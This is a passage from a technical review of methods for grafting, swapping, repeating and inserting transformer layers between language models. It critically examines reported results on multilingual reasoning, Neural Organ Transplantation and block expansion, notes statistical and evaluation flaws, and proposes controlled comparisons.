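A third experiment put layers 15–22 of the Llama reasoning donor into the medical model. The mathematics score rose by 3.4 points, though the confidence interval included zero, and 90.7 percent of the medical answers that had been correct stayed correct. Layers 10–17 gave the largest gain in mathematics. Medical accuracy didn't change with those layers, because the 134 answers that went from right to wrong were offset by 134 that went from wrong to right.

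### English reasoning layers in other languages

Bandarkar and colleagues introduced layer swapping in 2024 after looking at where fine-tuning had changed their models. Mathematics training had left the first half of the layers mostly unchanged. Language training had changed the attention weights most, especially in the first and last few layers. When they restored the mathematics model's first five and last two layers to their original values, the model kept its improved scores, so they could put the language model's layers in those positions. Swapping anywhere from three to five layers at the bottom and up to two at the top worked about equally well.

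Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, applied the method to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Such models usually reason in English, whatever the language of the question, so people who don't read English can't easily check the reasoning. Training a model to reason in the user's language tends to make it somewhat less accurate. Lasbordes and colleagues wanted to recover that accuracy while keeping the reasoning in that language.

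They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili, on about 10 billion tokens per language. For each language other than English, they also trained a comparison model that read and answered in that language but reasoned in English, and they used its score as the target. They then copied a run of middle layers from the English model into each of the models fine-tuned in the other five languages.

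They chose the layers by subtracting the base model's weights from each fine-tuned model's weights and comparing the changes across languages. In layers 13–22, the changes for different languages pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.6. The directions were much less similar near both ends of the network. The size of the changes was similar throughout, so once again it would not have identified the layers.

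They also tried seven ten-layer windows in the French model and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks and how much of the reasoning stayed in French. Only windows that ended by layer 22 kept nearly all of the reasoning in French. Accuracy improved noticeably only when the window included the middle layers. The window covering layers 13–22 did well on both measures.

The French model averaged 72.36 percent before the graft and 74.74 after it, and the target was 75.04. The share of the gap that the graft closed is

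$$\frac{74.74 - 72.36}{75.04 - 72.36} = \frac{2.38}{2.68} \approx 89\%$$

The results behind this 89 percent average vary widely. The French model gained 4.6 points on school-level word problems and ended up above the target. The graft closed about half of the gap on AIME problems, so 89 percent is much too high an estimate for hard mathematics. It closed almost none of the gap on a test of general knowledge.

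| Language | Layers copied | Before | After | Target | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 13–22 | 72.36 | 74.74 | 75.04 | 89% |
| German | 13–22 | 72.59 | 75.15 | 75.67 | 83% |
| Spanish | 13–22 | 72.41 | 74.80 | 74.32 | All |
| Swahili | 13–22 | 66.98 | 69.09 | 70.52 | 60% |
| Chinese | 13–20 | 70.80 | 71.62 | 73.89 | 27% |

The French result is the least trustworthy of the first four, because Lasbordes and colleagues chose the window using the same French benchmarks. They reused it for German, Spanish and Swahili without another search, and all three models improved by more than two points. Because the benchmarks are mostly translations of the same questions, this shows that the window works in other languages but is weaker evidence that it works on new questions.

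The window failed for Chinese because about 60 percent of the reasoning traces switched from Chinese to English partway through. Apparently the layers that determine the output language start a little earlier for Chinese, and the graft had replaced some of them. Cutting the window to layers 13–20 kept the reasoning in Chinese but left a gain of only 0.8 points. Lasbordes and colleagues caught the switch by running a language detector on the reasoning. An accuracy test could easily miss such a switch, because these models score higher when they reason in English.

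Lasbordes and colleagues also tested donors trained in other languages. Copying layers 13–22 from the German or Chinese model into the French one gave 72.12 and 72.34 percent, no better than the original 72.36, so the gain came from something in the English model. They suggest that multilingual models reason internally in a form close to English, which English training can build on directly. Alternatively, the English model may just have had better data, since the training text for all the other languages was machine-translated. The German and Chinese donors had translated data too, so this test can't separate the two explanations.

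The same approach also raised the French average of SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from a different developer, from 53.6 to 55.0 percent, against a target of 55.5. The English layers don't seem to have displaced much local knowledge. On Global-PIQA, a test of everyday and cultural knowledge written by native speakers of each language, scores rose by about two points in German, Spanish and Swahili and fell by less than one in French and Chinese.

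### Choosing single matrices by activation

To decide which single matrices to copy, Yoon and colleagues run both models on the task and record the average size of each matrix's output at every step $t$. A matrix's score is how much that size differs between donor and host:

$$a_m(t) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |h_{m,i}(t)|, \qquad s(m) = \text{average of } \left|a_m^{\text{donor}}(t) - a_m^{\text{host}}(t)\right|$$

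The method then copies the $K$ matrices with the highest scores. The score takes little compute, but it compares only the size of the outputs. If a matrix produces (3, −1) in the donor and (−1, 3) in the host, the average absolute value is 2 in both models and the score is zero, even though the outputs are very different.

They tested the method on 50 mathematics problems with five limits on answer length. At each limit, they copied from the better model to the weaker one and tried five values of $K$ from 8 to 128. The table shows the best result at each limit, converted from percentages to correct answers out of 50.

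| Models | Token limit | Host | Donor | Host after graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 | 32 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| | 64 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| | 128 | 8 | 15 | 13 |
| | 256 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| | 512 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and instruction-tuned | 32 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| | 64 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | 128 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| | 256 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| | 512 | 3 | 15 | 7 |

Yoon and colleagues describe the first row as a doubling of accuracy, from 6 to 12 percent, and as a "recovery" of 300 percent of the gap between host and donor. The doubling amounts to three more correct answers, and the gap was one question. Even if the graft fixed three answers and broke none, that would happen by chance one time in eight if each changed answer were equally likely to be fixed or broken.

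The evidence is even weaker because Yoon and colleagues picked the best of five values of $K$ on the same 50 questions they used to report the result, and some value would probably have looked good by luck. They report no comparison with randomly chosen matrices, which would show whether the activation score is useful. In eight of the ten rows, running the donor alone would have worked at least as well.

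A limit of 32 tokens is also an odd test of mathematics, since few solutions fit in so short an answer. A graft that made the host state its answer sooner would raise its accuracy on the test without making it better at mathematics. The Gemma results at 256 and 512 tokens are more believable because the host had room to write out its solutions. It gained three and four correct answers but remained far behind the donor. The experiments show that copying selected matrices between related models can leave the host working, but they aren't good evidence that the score selects the right matrices.

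### Repeating a model's own layers

A builder who repeats a model's own layers also has to choose where to put the copies, and published results show how easy it is to choose badly. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes how Ng reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in mid-2024 without training a model or changing any weights. The sequel, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (Ng, 2026), explains that the model repeats seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B. Ng found the block using only hard mathematics questions and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, so the leaderboard, which used other benchmarks, served as a held-out test.

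The model card, by dnhkng (Ng's username), lists relative gains of 17.72 percent on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and 8.16 percent on hard mathematics. The absolute gains, calculated from the final scores, were about 3.6 points on MuSR, 2.9 on mathematics and 1.1 on the average of all six benchmarks. The score for following instructions fell by 2.05 percent, or about 1.7 points. This contradicts the forum post *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (dnhkng, 2026), which reports that every benchmark improved. The post also reports that repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse.

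Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, tries to predict which layers to repeat without testing every block. The method measures how much each layer changes the hidden state and looks for the point, usually in the first quarter of the network, where the changes settle to a steady size. It also considers the last few layers, where changes are unusually large. Ten short texts are enough to run it. Panuganti then measured the effect of repetition on 250 reasoning questions:

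| Model | Weights | Before | After | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral | 7.2B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps small models, up to about 3 billion weights, and harms those of 7 billion or more. The table fits that rule, but several of the changes amount to only a few answers. The scores before repetition are also strange, since the 1.5B Qwen model beats the 7.6B one by almost ten points. The scoring program looked for the expected answer anywhere in the output, so some of these differences may reflect how a model writes its answers more than how well it reasons. The test included no model between 20 and 32 billion weights, and Ng's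 72-billion-weight model is a clear exception to any rule that larger models get worse.

The Mistral model also shows that a small test can mislead. Repeating three early layers raised its score on a narrow reasoning test from 29.4 to 70.6 percent. The test probably had only 17 questions, since those percentages match 5 and 12 correct answers out of 17. On the 250 questions, the same model gave 14 fewer correct answers.

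In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tried repeating every possible block of layers in Qwen3-8B, a model above the supposed limit. Repeating layers 18–22 improved its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Panuganti's method recommends repeating layers 8–10 or 33–35 in the same model. The two studies used different tests, but the mismatch is still a reason to try a recommended block before relying on the prediction.

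The result for layers 18–22 also needs caution, because the best of the 666 possible blocks in a 36-layer model will look good partly by luck. In a later experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues used validation questions to choose one fixed arrangement of skipped and repeated layers for each of five difficulty levels in mathematics. On 500 new questions per level, Qwen3-8B averaged 33.5 percent with its normal layers and 33.0 percent with the chosen arrangements.

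When researchers searched for a separate layer arrangement for each question, checking candidates against the right answer, they found a working one for 88.5 percent of the easiest questions. The normal model solved about 48 percent of them. A large enough search can find a layer order that happens to produce almost any answer, so success during the search is weak evidence of how the same order will do on other questions.

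Only Qwen3-32B improved clearly with a fixed arrangement, from 38.2 to 47.3 percent at the middle level. But the test cut answers off after 50 tokens, and Westerhoff and colleagues found that the arrangement made the model answer before the cutoff without reasoning any better. On MMLU-Pro, they found that arrangements had adapted to the right answer's position among the options rather than its content. Either effect could make a graft from another model look better than it is.

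### Choosing a span and running a held-out check

A builder can reasonably start with the middle of the network and leave the host's first and last few layers in place. The language experiments support this, and in Qwen3-8B accuracy collapsed when a repeated or skipped block crossed layer 6. But the best-tested spans vary widely, starting 40 to 75 percent of the way through the model and replacing 15 to 35 percent of the layers. Analyzing activations or weight changes can suggest a span, but the builder should still test it against blocks of the same length at other positions. Moving the block two layers at a time, as Lee and colleagues did, takes about 13 tests in a 32-layer model.

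Before any of these tests, the builder should divide the questions into two sets, one for choosing the donor checkpoint, the position and the length, and one to run only once, after those choices are final. The second set should at least contain different questions on the same subject, not just translations of the first set, though a separate benchmark is better. The test should allow answers of normal length and shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions.

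The final comparison needs the ungrafted host, the whole donor and a graft of equal length from another position. A graft from a related donor without the skill, like the German and Chinese models in the French experiment, shows whether the skill itself made the difference. For each question, the builder should record whether the graft fixed a wrong answer or broke a right one. With $n$ questions, the change in accuracy and its approximate standard error are:

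$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{fixed} - \text{broken}}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\text{fixed} + \text{broken}}}{n}$$

When Lee and colleagues put reasoning layers 15–22 into the medical model, they fixed 101 of its 1,273 medical answers and broke 86. The net gain is 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.1, so it could easily be chance. If another graft fixes or breaks a similar share of answers, about 15 percent, a three-point gain needs roughly 650 questions to reach two standard errors. With 50 questions, the standard error would be more than five points.

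The builder should also test something the host already does well and the donor was not meant to improve, and read some of the output for changes that no score measures, such as a switch of language or endless repetition. The builder should test separately whether the host still refuses dangerous requests, because this was not a criterion for choosing layers in any of these experiments.

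## Training a block separately and saving it as a file

The donors in the experiments so far were complete, already trained models. In January 2026, Al-Zuraiqi proposed Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT), a method for sharing a skill without sharing its private data. The maker trains only the three copied layers. Al-Zuraiqi reports perplexities 2.8 to 38.6 times lower than LoRA's, with training 2 to 28 times faster.

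Other results in the same paper contradict these figures. The best evidence for training a few layers at a time comes from work in which the new layers stay in the network they were trained in.

### Copying three layers and training them

In a model with $L$ layers, the block is three layers long and starts a third of the way up, at layer $s = \lfloor L/3 \rfloor$. In GPT-2, which has 12 layers, the block is layers 4–6.

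| Model | Layers | Block | Reported weights in block | Share of model | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 4–6 | 21.3 million | 17.1% | 81 MB |
| TinyLlama | 22 | 7–9 | 197.7 million | 18.0% | 751 MB |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 8–10 | 3.05 billion | 14.6% | 11.6 GB |

The copied layers can't process text alone, because they take in hidden states and give out hidden states. Al-Zuraiqi therefore builds a small model around them:

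```
tokens → embedding (frozen) → three donor layers → output head → next-token probabilities
```

Training adjusts the donor layers $\mathcal{O}$ to make each correct next token more probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t};\ \mathcal{O})$$

The training set was 1,000 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They averaged 156 tokens, and training went through them five times.

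In this arrangement the block is a complete three-layer language model, so its input and output differ from those it had before and those it will have in a host. Inside GPT-2, layers 4–6 receive hidden states that four earlier layers have processed, and they pass their results to layer 7. In the training model they receive raw embeddings and pass their results directly to the output head. Al-Zuraiqi uses the change of input to explain why blocks worked best near the bottom of a host, where hidden states still resemble embeddings. The change of output is also a problem there, because a block that replaces layers 1–3 has been trained to produce final predictions, but eight more layers still have to process its output.

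### Saving the file

The file, `donor_layers.pt`, contains each layer's weights and number, the original model's name and the hidden dimension, and records the training dataset, settings and final scores. A short code computed from the architecture lets the loading program reject a host with the wrong hidden dimension, attention heads, normalisation or activation function. These checks cover only shape and design, so a host that matches on them would pass even if its hidden space used entirely different coordinates. The `.pt` format also carries security risks.

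The sizes reported for the two larger models are too big for three layers. Three TinyLlama layers have 132.1 million weights and the model's output head has 65.5 million, which add up to the 197.7 million in the table. The figures in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) work out to 2.47 billion weights for three layers and 0.58 billion for the output head, or 3.05 billion in total. The file sizes also suggest this, since three TinyLlama layers at four bytes per weight would take up about 530 MB.

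The saved block therefore seems to include the output head, although the published procedure updates and saves only the layers. GPT-2's count may be right because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both its embedding and its output head.

Separate blocks also make large files. The file for three of GPT-OSS-20B's 24 layers is almost as large as the whole released model, which takes up only 12.8 GiB because OpenAI compresses most of its weights to 4.25 bits each. The LoRA adapter in the comparison has about 0.01 percent as many parameters as the model and would need only a few megabytes.

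A builder can script this step so that others can check it. *BrainSurgery* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which the user writes changes to a checkpoint as an explicit plan. The plan can include tests that must pass and a comparison of the weights before and after the changes.

### Joining the block to a host

Al-Zuraiqi tried two ways of placing the block at position $p$. In *direct replacement*, the donor layers take the place of host layers $p$ to $p+2$ and receive the host's hidden states unchanged. In *bridge-mediated insertion*, a linear stitching layer translates the hidden state on each side of the block:

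$$h_{\text{out}} = \psi_{\text{out}}\big(\mathcal{O}^*(\psi_{\text{in}}(h_{\text{in}}))\big), \qquad \psi(h) = hW + b$$

Here $\mathcal{O}^*$ is the trained block. Each bridge starts with $W$ as the identity matrix and $b$ as zero, so at first it outputs its input unchanged. For GPT-2, the two bridges have about 1.2 million parameters in total.

To justify linear bridges, Al-Zuraiqi states that if the hidden states on the two sides of a seam have a cosine similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, some linear map converts one into the other with a relative error of at most $\epsilon$. He gives no proof, and the bound is wrong. Suppose the donor's hidden states equal the host's plus random noise at right angles to them, and the cosine similarity is 0.9. No linear map can predict the noise, so a relative error of about $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ remains, more than four times the bound of 0.1.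 Linear bridges may still work in practice, but high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Repair training

After joining the parts, the recipient briefly trains the graft. With direct replacement, the recipient trains the donor layers and one host layer on each side together for three to five passes through the data, and keeps the rest of the host frozen. The five trained layers contain 28.5 percent of GPT-2's parameters. With bridges, the recipient trains the bridges alone for one pass, then the bridges and donor layers together for two more. The bridges and donor layers have 18.0 percent as many parameters as GPT-2.

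Repair training therefore keeps changing the donor layers, so the layers in the finished graft no longer exactly match those in the file. Repair training also needs text, and Al-Zuraiqi describes only one training set. If the repairs used the same WikiText passages, the host was trained directly on the donor's data, and the experiment did not test whether a recipient can do without that data.

Kim and colleagues, who built SOLAR by stacking two copies of one model, suggest why some grafts need less repair than others. Stacking two whole 32-layer copies would make layer 32 feed layer 1. They cut eight layers from each side of the seam so that layer 24 feeds layer 9 instead, and they credit the smaller jump for the model's quick recovery. They didn't test the larger jump, but if they are right, measuring the mismatch at a seam may help in estimating how much repair a graft will need.

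On GPT-2, direct replacement gave lower perplexity than bridges for every amount of training text:

| Training passages | Direct replacement | Bridges |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.30 | 41.48 |
| 500 | 27.52 | 37.85 |
| 1,000 | 27.99 | 38.68 |
| 2,000 | 29.12 | 40.22 |

The comparison gives direct replacement an advantage, because only that version trains two of the host's own layers, so it doesn't show that bridges are worse when everything else is equal. Both methods also got slightly worse when the number of passages rose from 500 to 2,000, which is odd because more text of the same kind normally helps.

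Al-Zuraiqi also measured how far the bridges moved from the identity matrix. The distance grew from 4.79 with 100 passages to 13.70 with 2,000, which Al-Zuraiqi takes as evidence that the donor learned features of the domain instead of memorising examples. But more passages also mean more training steps, and weights tend to drift further from their starting point as training continues. A run with the same number of steps on fewer passages would separate the two explanations.

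### Results for position and for several blocks

In all three models, blocks near the bottom scored best.

| Model | Positions tried | Best perplexity | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 3.50 at position 1 | 9.58 at position 10 |
| TinyLlama | 3, 7, 11, 15, 18 | 1.00 at position 3 | 1.63 at position 18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 1.00 at position 4 | 3.88 at position 20 |

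Al-Zuraiqi recommends taking a block from the middle of the donor, placing it in the first quarter of the host and joining it by direct replacement. But the position tests may not have used direct replacement. A three-layer replacement would not fit at position 10 in GPT-2, where only layers 10 and 11 remain. The TinyLlama test at position 18 used bridges, since Al-Zuraiqi reports a bridge measurement for it.

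Adding more blocks soon stopped helping. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 4.23 with one block to 6.76 with two and 18.91 with three. TinyLlama's fell from 54.24 to 43.60 with a second block, then rose to 57.44 with a third. GPT-OSS-20B's went from 29.27 to 29.17 with a second block, a change too small to be meaningful, and there is no result for three. Every block was trained on the same domain, so these results don't show whether a host could combine a medical block with a legal one.

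The method did worse on models that aren't built to predict the next token. On BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, NOT scored 3.00 and LoRA 2.21. On T5, which has separate parts for reading and writing, NOT scored 28.65 and LoRA 5.92. Al-Zuraiqi suspects that attention in both directions ties layers more closely together. Alternatively, the advantage on next-token models may come from faulty measurement.

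### The scores contradict each other

The same kind of block has very different perplexities in different parts of the paper:

| Test | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best position | 3.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One block, in the test of several blocks | 4.23 | 54.24 | 29.27 |
| Main comparison with LoRA | 17.33 | 54.15 | 34.56 |
| Cross-domain test, on the training domain | 558.1 | 1,083.1 | 11,932.4 |
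| Untouched model | 697.76 | 1,493.16 | 397.78 |

Some variation is normal when the position or the test text changes. Al-Zuraiqi says the cross-domain test used harder text, but this hardly accounts for a range from 1.00 to 11,932.

A perplexity that rounds to 1.00 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability above 99.5 percent. No model can do this on ordinary prose it hasn't seen. In *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, expanded models with 1.72 and 11.5 billion weights scored between 7.7 and 13.9 on WikiText after training on 1.5 billion tokens. The scores for untouched models are just as implausible because they are so high. TinyLlama's 1,493 is about a hundred times the score of a similarly sized Llama model in that study that had been trained further on general web text.

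The program may have included padding, the filler tokens that bring short passages up to a fixed length, in its scores. With a limit of 512 tokens and passages averaging 156, padding could make up 70 percent of each input. An untouched model predicts padding badly, and a little training fixes this, so including it would inflate the scores of untouched models and lower those of trained ones.

But padding can't fully explain a score of 1.00. If the model predicted all the filler perfectly and real text had a perplexity of 10, the combined score would still be about $10^{0.3} \approx 2$. The model must also have had access to the answers, perhaps because test passages were in the training set or because a missing attention mask let it see later tokens. Al-Zuraiqi links to code and checkpoints, so someone may be able to find the cause.

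### The advantage over LoRA

The paper compares NOT with LoRA on GPT-2 twice, each time on WikiText with 1,000 training passages.

| | Main comparison | Comparison of resources |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, perplexity | 17.33 | 27.99 direct; 38.68 with bridges |
| LoRA, perplexity | 668.40 | 38.51 |
| Full fine-tuning, perplexity | 1,352.05 | 35.50 |
| NOT, training time | 12.8 s | 40.7 s direct; 27.7 s with bridges |
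| LoRA, training time | 29.8 s | 32.1 s |

The claimed 38.6-fold advantage is the ratio $668.40 / 17.33$. In the second comparison, the ratio is $38.51 / 27.99$, or about 1.4, and NOT with bridges is no better than LoRA. Direct replacement also takes longer than LoRA, so the speed advantage disappears. Both comparisons list LoRA at rank 8, but it trains 1.29 percent of the weights in one and 0.24 percent in the other, so the settings must have differed in a way the paper does not explain.

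The second comparison is more believable, because fine-tuning on Wikipedia text should make a model better at predicting Wikipedia text. In the main comparison, full fine-tuning nearly doubled GPT-2's perplexity. Al-Zuraiqi attributes this to severe overfitting, but the same method with the same number of passages scored 35.50 in the second comparison.

The main comparison may not have involved a host. It lists 17.1 percent of GPT-2's weights as trained, which matches the three donor layers alone. The figure would be 28.5 percent with direct replacement and 18.0 percent with bridges. The score of 17.33 is also the same as the score in the test of saving and reloading the block. If both numbers come from the small training model, the 12.8 seconds do not include repair training, and the main comparison measures a different model from the one a recipient would use.

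### Other errors

Al-Zuraiqi gives GPT-OSS-20B a hidden dimension of 4,096, but OpenAI lists 2,880. The wrong number probably comes from the attention layers, which have 64 heads of 64 dimensions each, or 4,096 in total. The experiments can't have used bridges of that size, because a matrix with 4,096 rows can't be multiplied by a hidden state of 2,880 numbers. Still, a recipient who relied on the paper would reject a suitable host or try an unsuitable one.

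The software list has a similar problem. It names version 4.36.0 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, from December 2023, but the library did not support GPT-OSS until August 2025. Either the list is wrong or the experiments used additional code that the paper does not mention.

In the cross-domain test, GPT-OSS-20B with the graft had a perplexity of 11,932 on text from the training domain and 1,879 on text from elsewhere. Al-Zuraiqi interprets the lower figure as a possible benefit of scale. But the untouched model's perplexity was 398 in the main comparison, so the simpler explanation seems to be that the graft was badly broken on both kinds of text, and less so on the second.

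### What the transfer test shows

To test "lossless transfer", Al-Zuraiqi saved each trained block, loaded it again and got exactly the same perplexity. This confirms that the file is complete and that the loading code works. Any correctly saved set of weights should pass, including a LoRA adapter. The test doesn't show whether the block works in a different model.

The other experiments don't settle that either. Al-Zuraiqi acknowledges testing only within model families, and the paper lists just one next-token model from each family. So the donor and host seem to have started from identical weights, which is the easiest case. A hospital's partner running a different model would have no evidence that the block would help.

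NOT and adapters can both work without the training data, although Al-Zuraiqi's comparison of methods marks adapters as failing on this point. Elsewhere in the same paper, Al-Zuraiqi writes that adapters require "either access to training data or careful versioning", and careful versioning just means using the right base model. LoRA has the advantage over NOT here because it doesn't require repair training.

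A builder can copy three layers, train them separately, save them and run them in a network again. The second GPT-2 comparison suggests that the result can be modestly better than a small LoRA adapter, but the paper doesn't properly show that a block transfers a skill to a different model.

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest later work, by Yoon and colleagues, copies single trained matrices rather than training a separate block.

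### Training new layers inside a frozen host

A builder can avoid the artificial three-layer model by inserting new layers into the host first and training them there. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) introduced a widely used version of this called block expansion. It copies some of the host's layers, places each copy after its original, and sets two matrices in the copy to zero: the output matrix of the attention part and that of the feed-forward part. Since each part adds its result to the hidden state, the new layer at first adds nothing:

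$$h_{\text{next}} = h + 0 + 0 = h$$

The expanded model therefore starts out with exactly the host's behaviour, and no repair is needed. The builder then trains only the new layers.

Setting only the output matrices to zero makes the layer add nothing at first but still lets it learn. At the first training step, those matrices receive a useful gradient (the signal used to update the weights), and the rest of the layer can learn once they are no longer zero. Setting the normalisation weights to zero would also make the layer add nothing, but the feed-forward part could never start learning, because the inputs to its matrices and the gradients would both be zero.

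*LLaMA Pro* added eight layers to the 32 of Llama 2 7B and trained them on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 13.05 to 28.66, while MMLU went from 46.87 to 47.88. A smaller experiment on legal text compared several methods, with the LoRA adapter about as large as the new layers:

| Method | Average of five general tests | Law test |
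|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 58.15 | 65.34 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.01 | 70.63 |
| Eight new layers, spread through the model | 56.70 | 75.11 |
| Eight new layers at the top | 56.19 | 60.98 |
| Eight new layers at the bottom | 29.36 | 0.81 |

The spread-out layers learned the most about law, but LoRA preserved more general ability. Llama 2 7B averages 58.26 on the five general tests, so the expanded model lost about 1.5 points even though every original layer was frozen.

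The collapse at the bottom suggests that NOT's advice on position may not apply to other methods. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* found a much smaller effect when it spread 16 new layers over half of Llama 3.1 8B. The average score was 68.84 with the layers in the top half and 68.39 with them in the bottom half. Training was also faster with the layers in the top half, taking 12.9 hours instead of 14.9, because the training signal had fewer layers to travel back through.

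The same study also trained an unexpanded model on the same 1.5 billion tokens and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Updating the whole 8B model gave an average score of 66.25, compared with 68.52 for the method from *LLaMA Pro* and 68.84 for the study's own method. The main comparison doesn't include a score for the original model, so part of this gap may come from damage that full training caused and freezing layers avoided.

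The study also tested how much the copied weights contribute. New layers with random weights and zeroed output matrices reached 68.43, while copied layers with the same zeroing reached 68.82. Most of the result apparently came from training new layers in a frozen host, and copying trained layers added only 0.4 points. A NOT experiment therefore needs a randomly initialised block for comparison to show how much the copied donor layers matter.

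Later projects have used block expansion on larger models and changed the design of the new layers. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) reports preliminary trials of three ways to add 50 percent more layers. The developers then chose the *LLaMA Pro* method for Llama 3 70B. *MIDUS* (2025) replaces the feed-forward part of each inserted layer with a memory where the layer looks up information, to reduce the resources the added layers need.

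### A well-controlled example from speech

Yano, Suzuki and Watanabe (2026), in *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling*, added speech recognition to SmolLM2, a family of small text models. They inserted 25% more layers, froze the original ones, and trained on 48,000 hours of English speech. They also made the LoRA adapter as large as the new layers. The table shows results for the model with 1.7 billion weights. It gives word error rate, the percentage of words transcribed wrongly, for clear and harder recordings.

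| Method | Word error rate, clear / harder | Average of eight text tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | – | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.3 / 5.6 | 36.5 |
| LoRA | 3.2 / 7.1 | 33.4 |
| New layers, spread through the model | 2.4 / 5.5 | 60.8 |
| New layers in the top half | 2.9 / 6.3 | 66.4 |

The spread-out layers matched full fine-tuning on speech and kept far more of the text ability. Putting all the new layers in the top half preserved text ability better but made transcription worse, so the best position depends on whether text ability or transcription matters more. With layers designed for speech recognition, the error rates fell to 2.3 and 5.3, and the text score was 62.3.

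LoRA did unusually badly, particularly on the 360-million-weight model, where it got 11.3 percent of words wrong on clear recordings, compared with 3.1 percent for the spread-out layers. Yano and colleagues report a single peak learning rate, and an adapter of such high rank might do better with one chosen for it. LoRA preserved general ability best in the legal experiment, and this contrast also suggests that the outcome depends on how different the new material is from what the model already knows.

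Removing the new layers restores the original text model exactly. Yano and colleagues present this as a benefit of their method, but a LoRA adapter can also be removed if the builder hasn't merged it into the model. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) makes this point about an adapter that teaches a model to run some of its layers repeatedly. Training the adapter updated 6 million weights, compared with 180.6 million for full training of the same layers. At one setting, the two versions scored 53 and 59 out of 64. The difference could be due to chance, but the paper rightly warns that such a small test can't show that the two are equally good.

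These experiments are good evidence that a few new layers can learn a skill with limited damage to the host model, but they don't test NOT's main promise, because none of them moved the trained layers to another model.

### What a convincing test would compare

A proper test of NOT would train a block on text that the recipient never sees, then place the same file in at least three hosts: the model it came from, a fine-tuned relative, and a separately trained model with a stitch on each side of the block. All repair training would use public text. The test should measure perplexity, the skill the block was trained for (such as accuracy on medical questions for a medical block), and the abilities the host had before the graft.

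| Version to compare | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Untouched host | Its perplexity should match published values; if it doesn't, the evaluation is faulty |
| Host with its own layers and the same repair training | Shows how much of the gain comes from the repair text |
| Donor block without the private training, after the same repair | Shows what the private training added |
| A block with random weights, after the same repair | Shows what the copied layers added |
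| A linear map in place of the block | Shows whether the host needed anything at that position |
| LoRA, at its usual size and at the size of the block | Gives the simpler method a fair chance |
| New layers trained inside the frozen host | Shows what separate training costs in quality |

The linear map is a strong baseline. In *ReplaceMe*, Shopkhoev et al. (2025) removed up to a quarter of a model and replaced the missing layers with linear maps. The models kept about 90 percent of their performance without further training. If a donor block does no better than such a map, the host is probably compensating for the block rather than using it.

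LoRA needs the private text for training, so in this test the maker would train it on the original base model and send the finished adapter, just as with the block. The adapter may not fit at all on hosts that don't share that base, so a portable block would have to show its advantage there. Each version needs several random seeds and a separately chosen learning rate. The reported training time should include both the maker's training and the recipient's repairs, since a block that trains in eight seconds saves little time if every recipient then has to spend longer making it work.

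## What a recipient can do without the data, and what the weights reveal

A recipient can run a block without the data used to train it, but may need data to repair the joined model, test it and audit what the block learned. The weights can also reveal some of the original data. Researchers have recovered almost an entire novel from the weights of a published model, and they can often tell whether a particular record was in a fine-tuned model's training set.

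### Four tasks that may need data

| Task | Direct copy between models of one lineage | Separately trained block |
|---|---|---|
| Load the block | No data | No data |
| Repair the joined model | Often no repair, so no data | Some text, possibly public |
| Test the result | Questions on the new skill and on the host's old ones | The same, which may be hard to find for a private subject |
| Audit what the block learned | The training data, or the maker's help | The training data, or the maker's help |

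Lee et al. and Bandarkar et al. tested their direct copies without further training, but a separately trained block usually needs repair. Public text may be enough for that repair, as it was for stitching layers, though Al-Zuraiqi reports no repair on text the donor had not seen.

A recipient can easily test a block trained on mathematics, since anyone can download problems. Testing a block trained on patient records requires realistic medical cases, which may be almost as hard to get as the records. Without the training data, the recipient also can't rule out that the donor saw the test questions during training, so a high score could reflect memorised answers rather than the skill being tested.

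An audit depends on the data most of all. Al-Zuraiqi's file names the dataset but doesn't show whether it contained errors, stolen text or people's addresses. A recipient can query the grafted model and check records they already hold. Only someone with the full dataset can measure how much of it the weights reveal, so the maker is best placed to run that test before release.

### Two meanings of privacy

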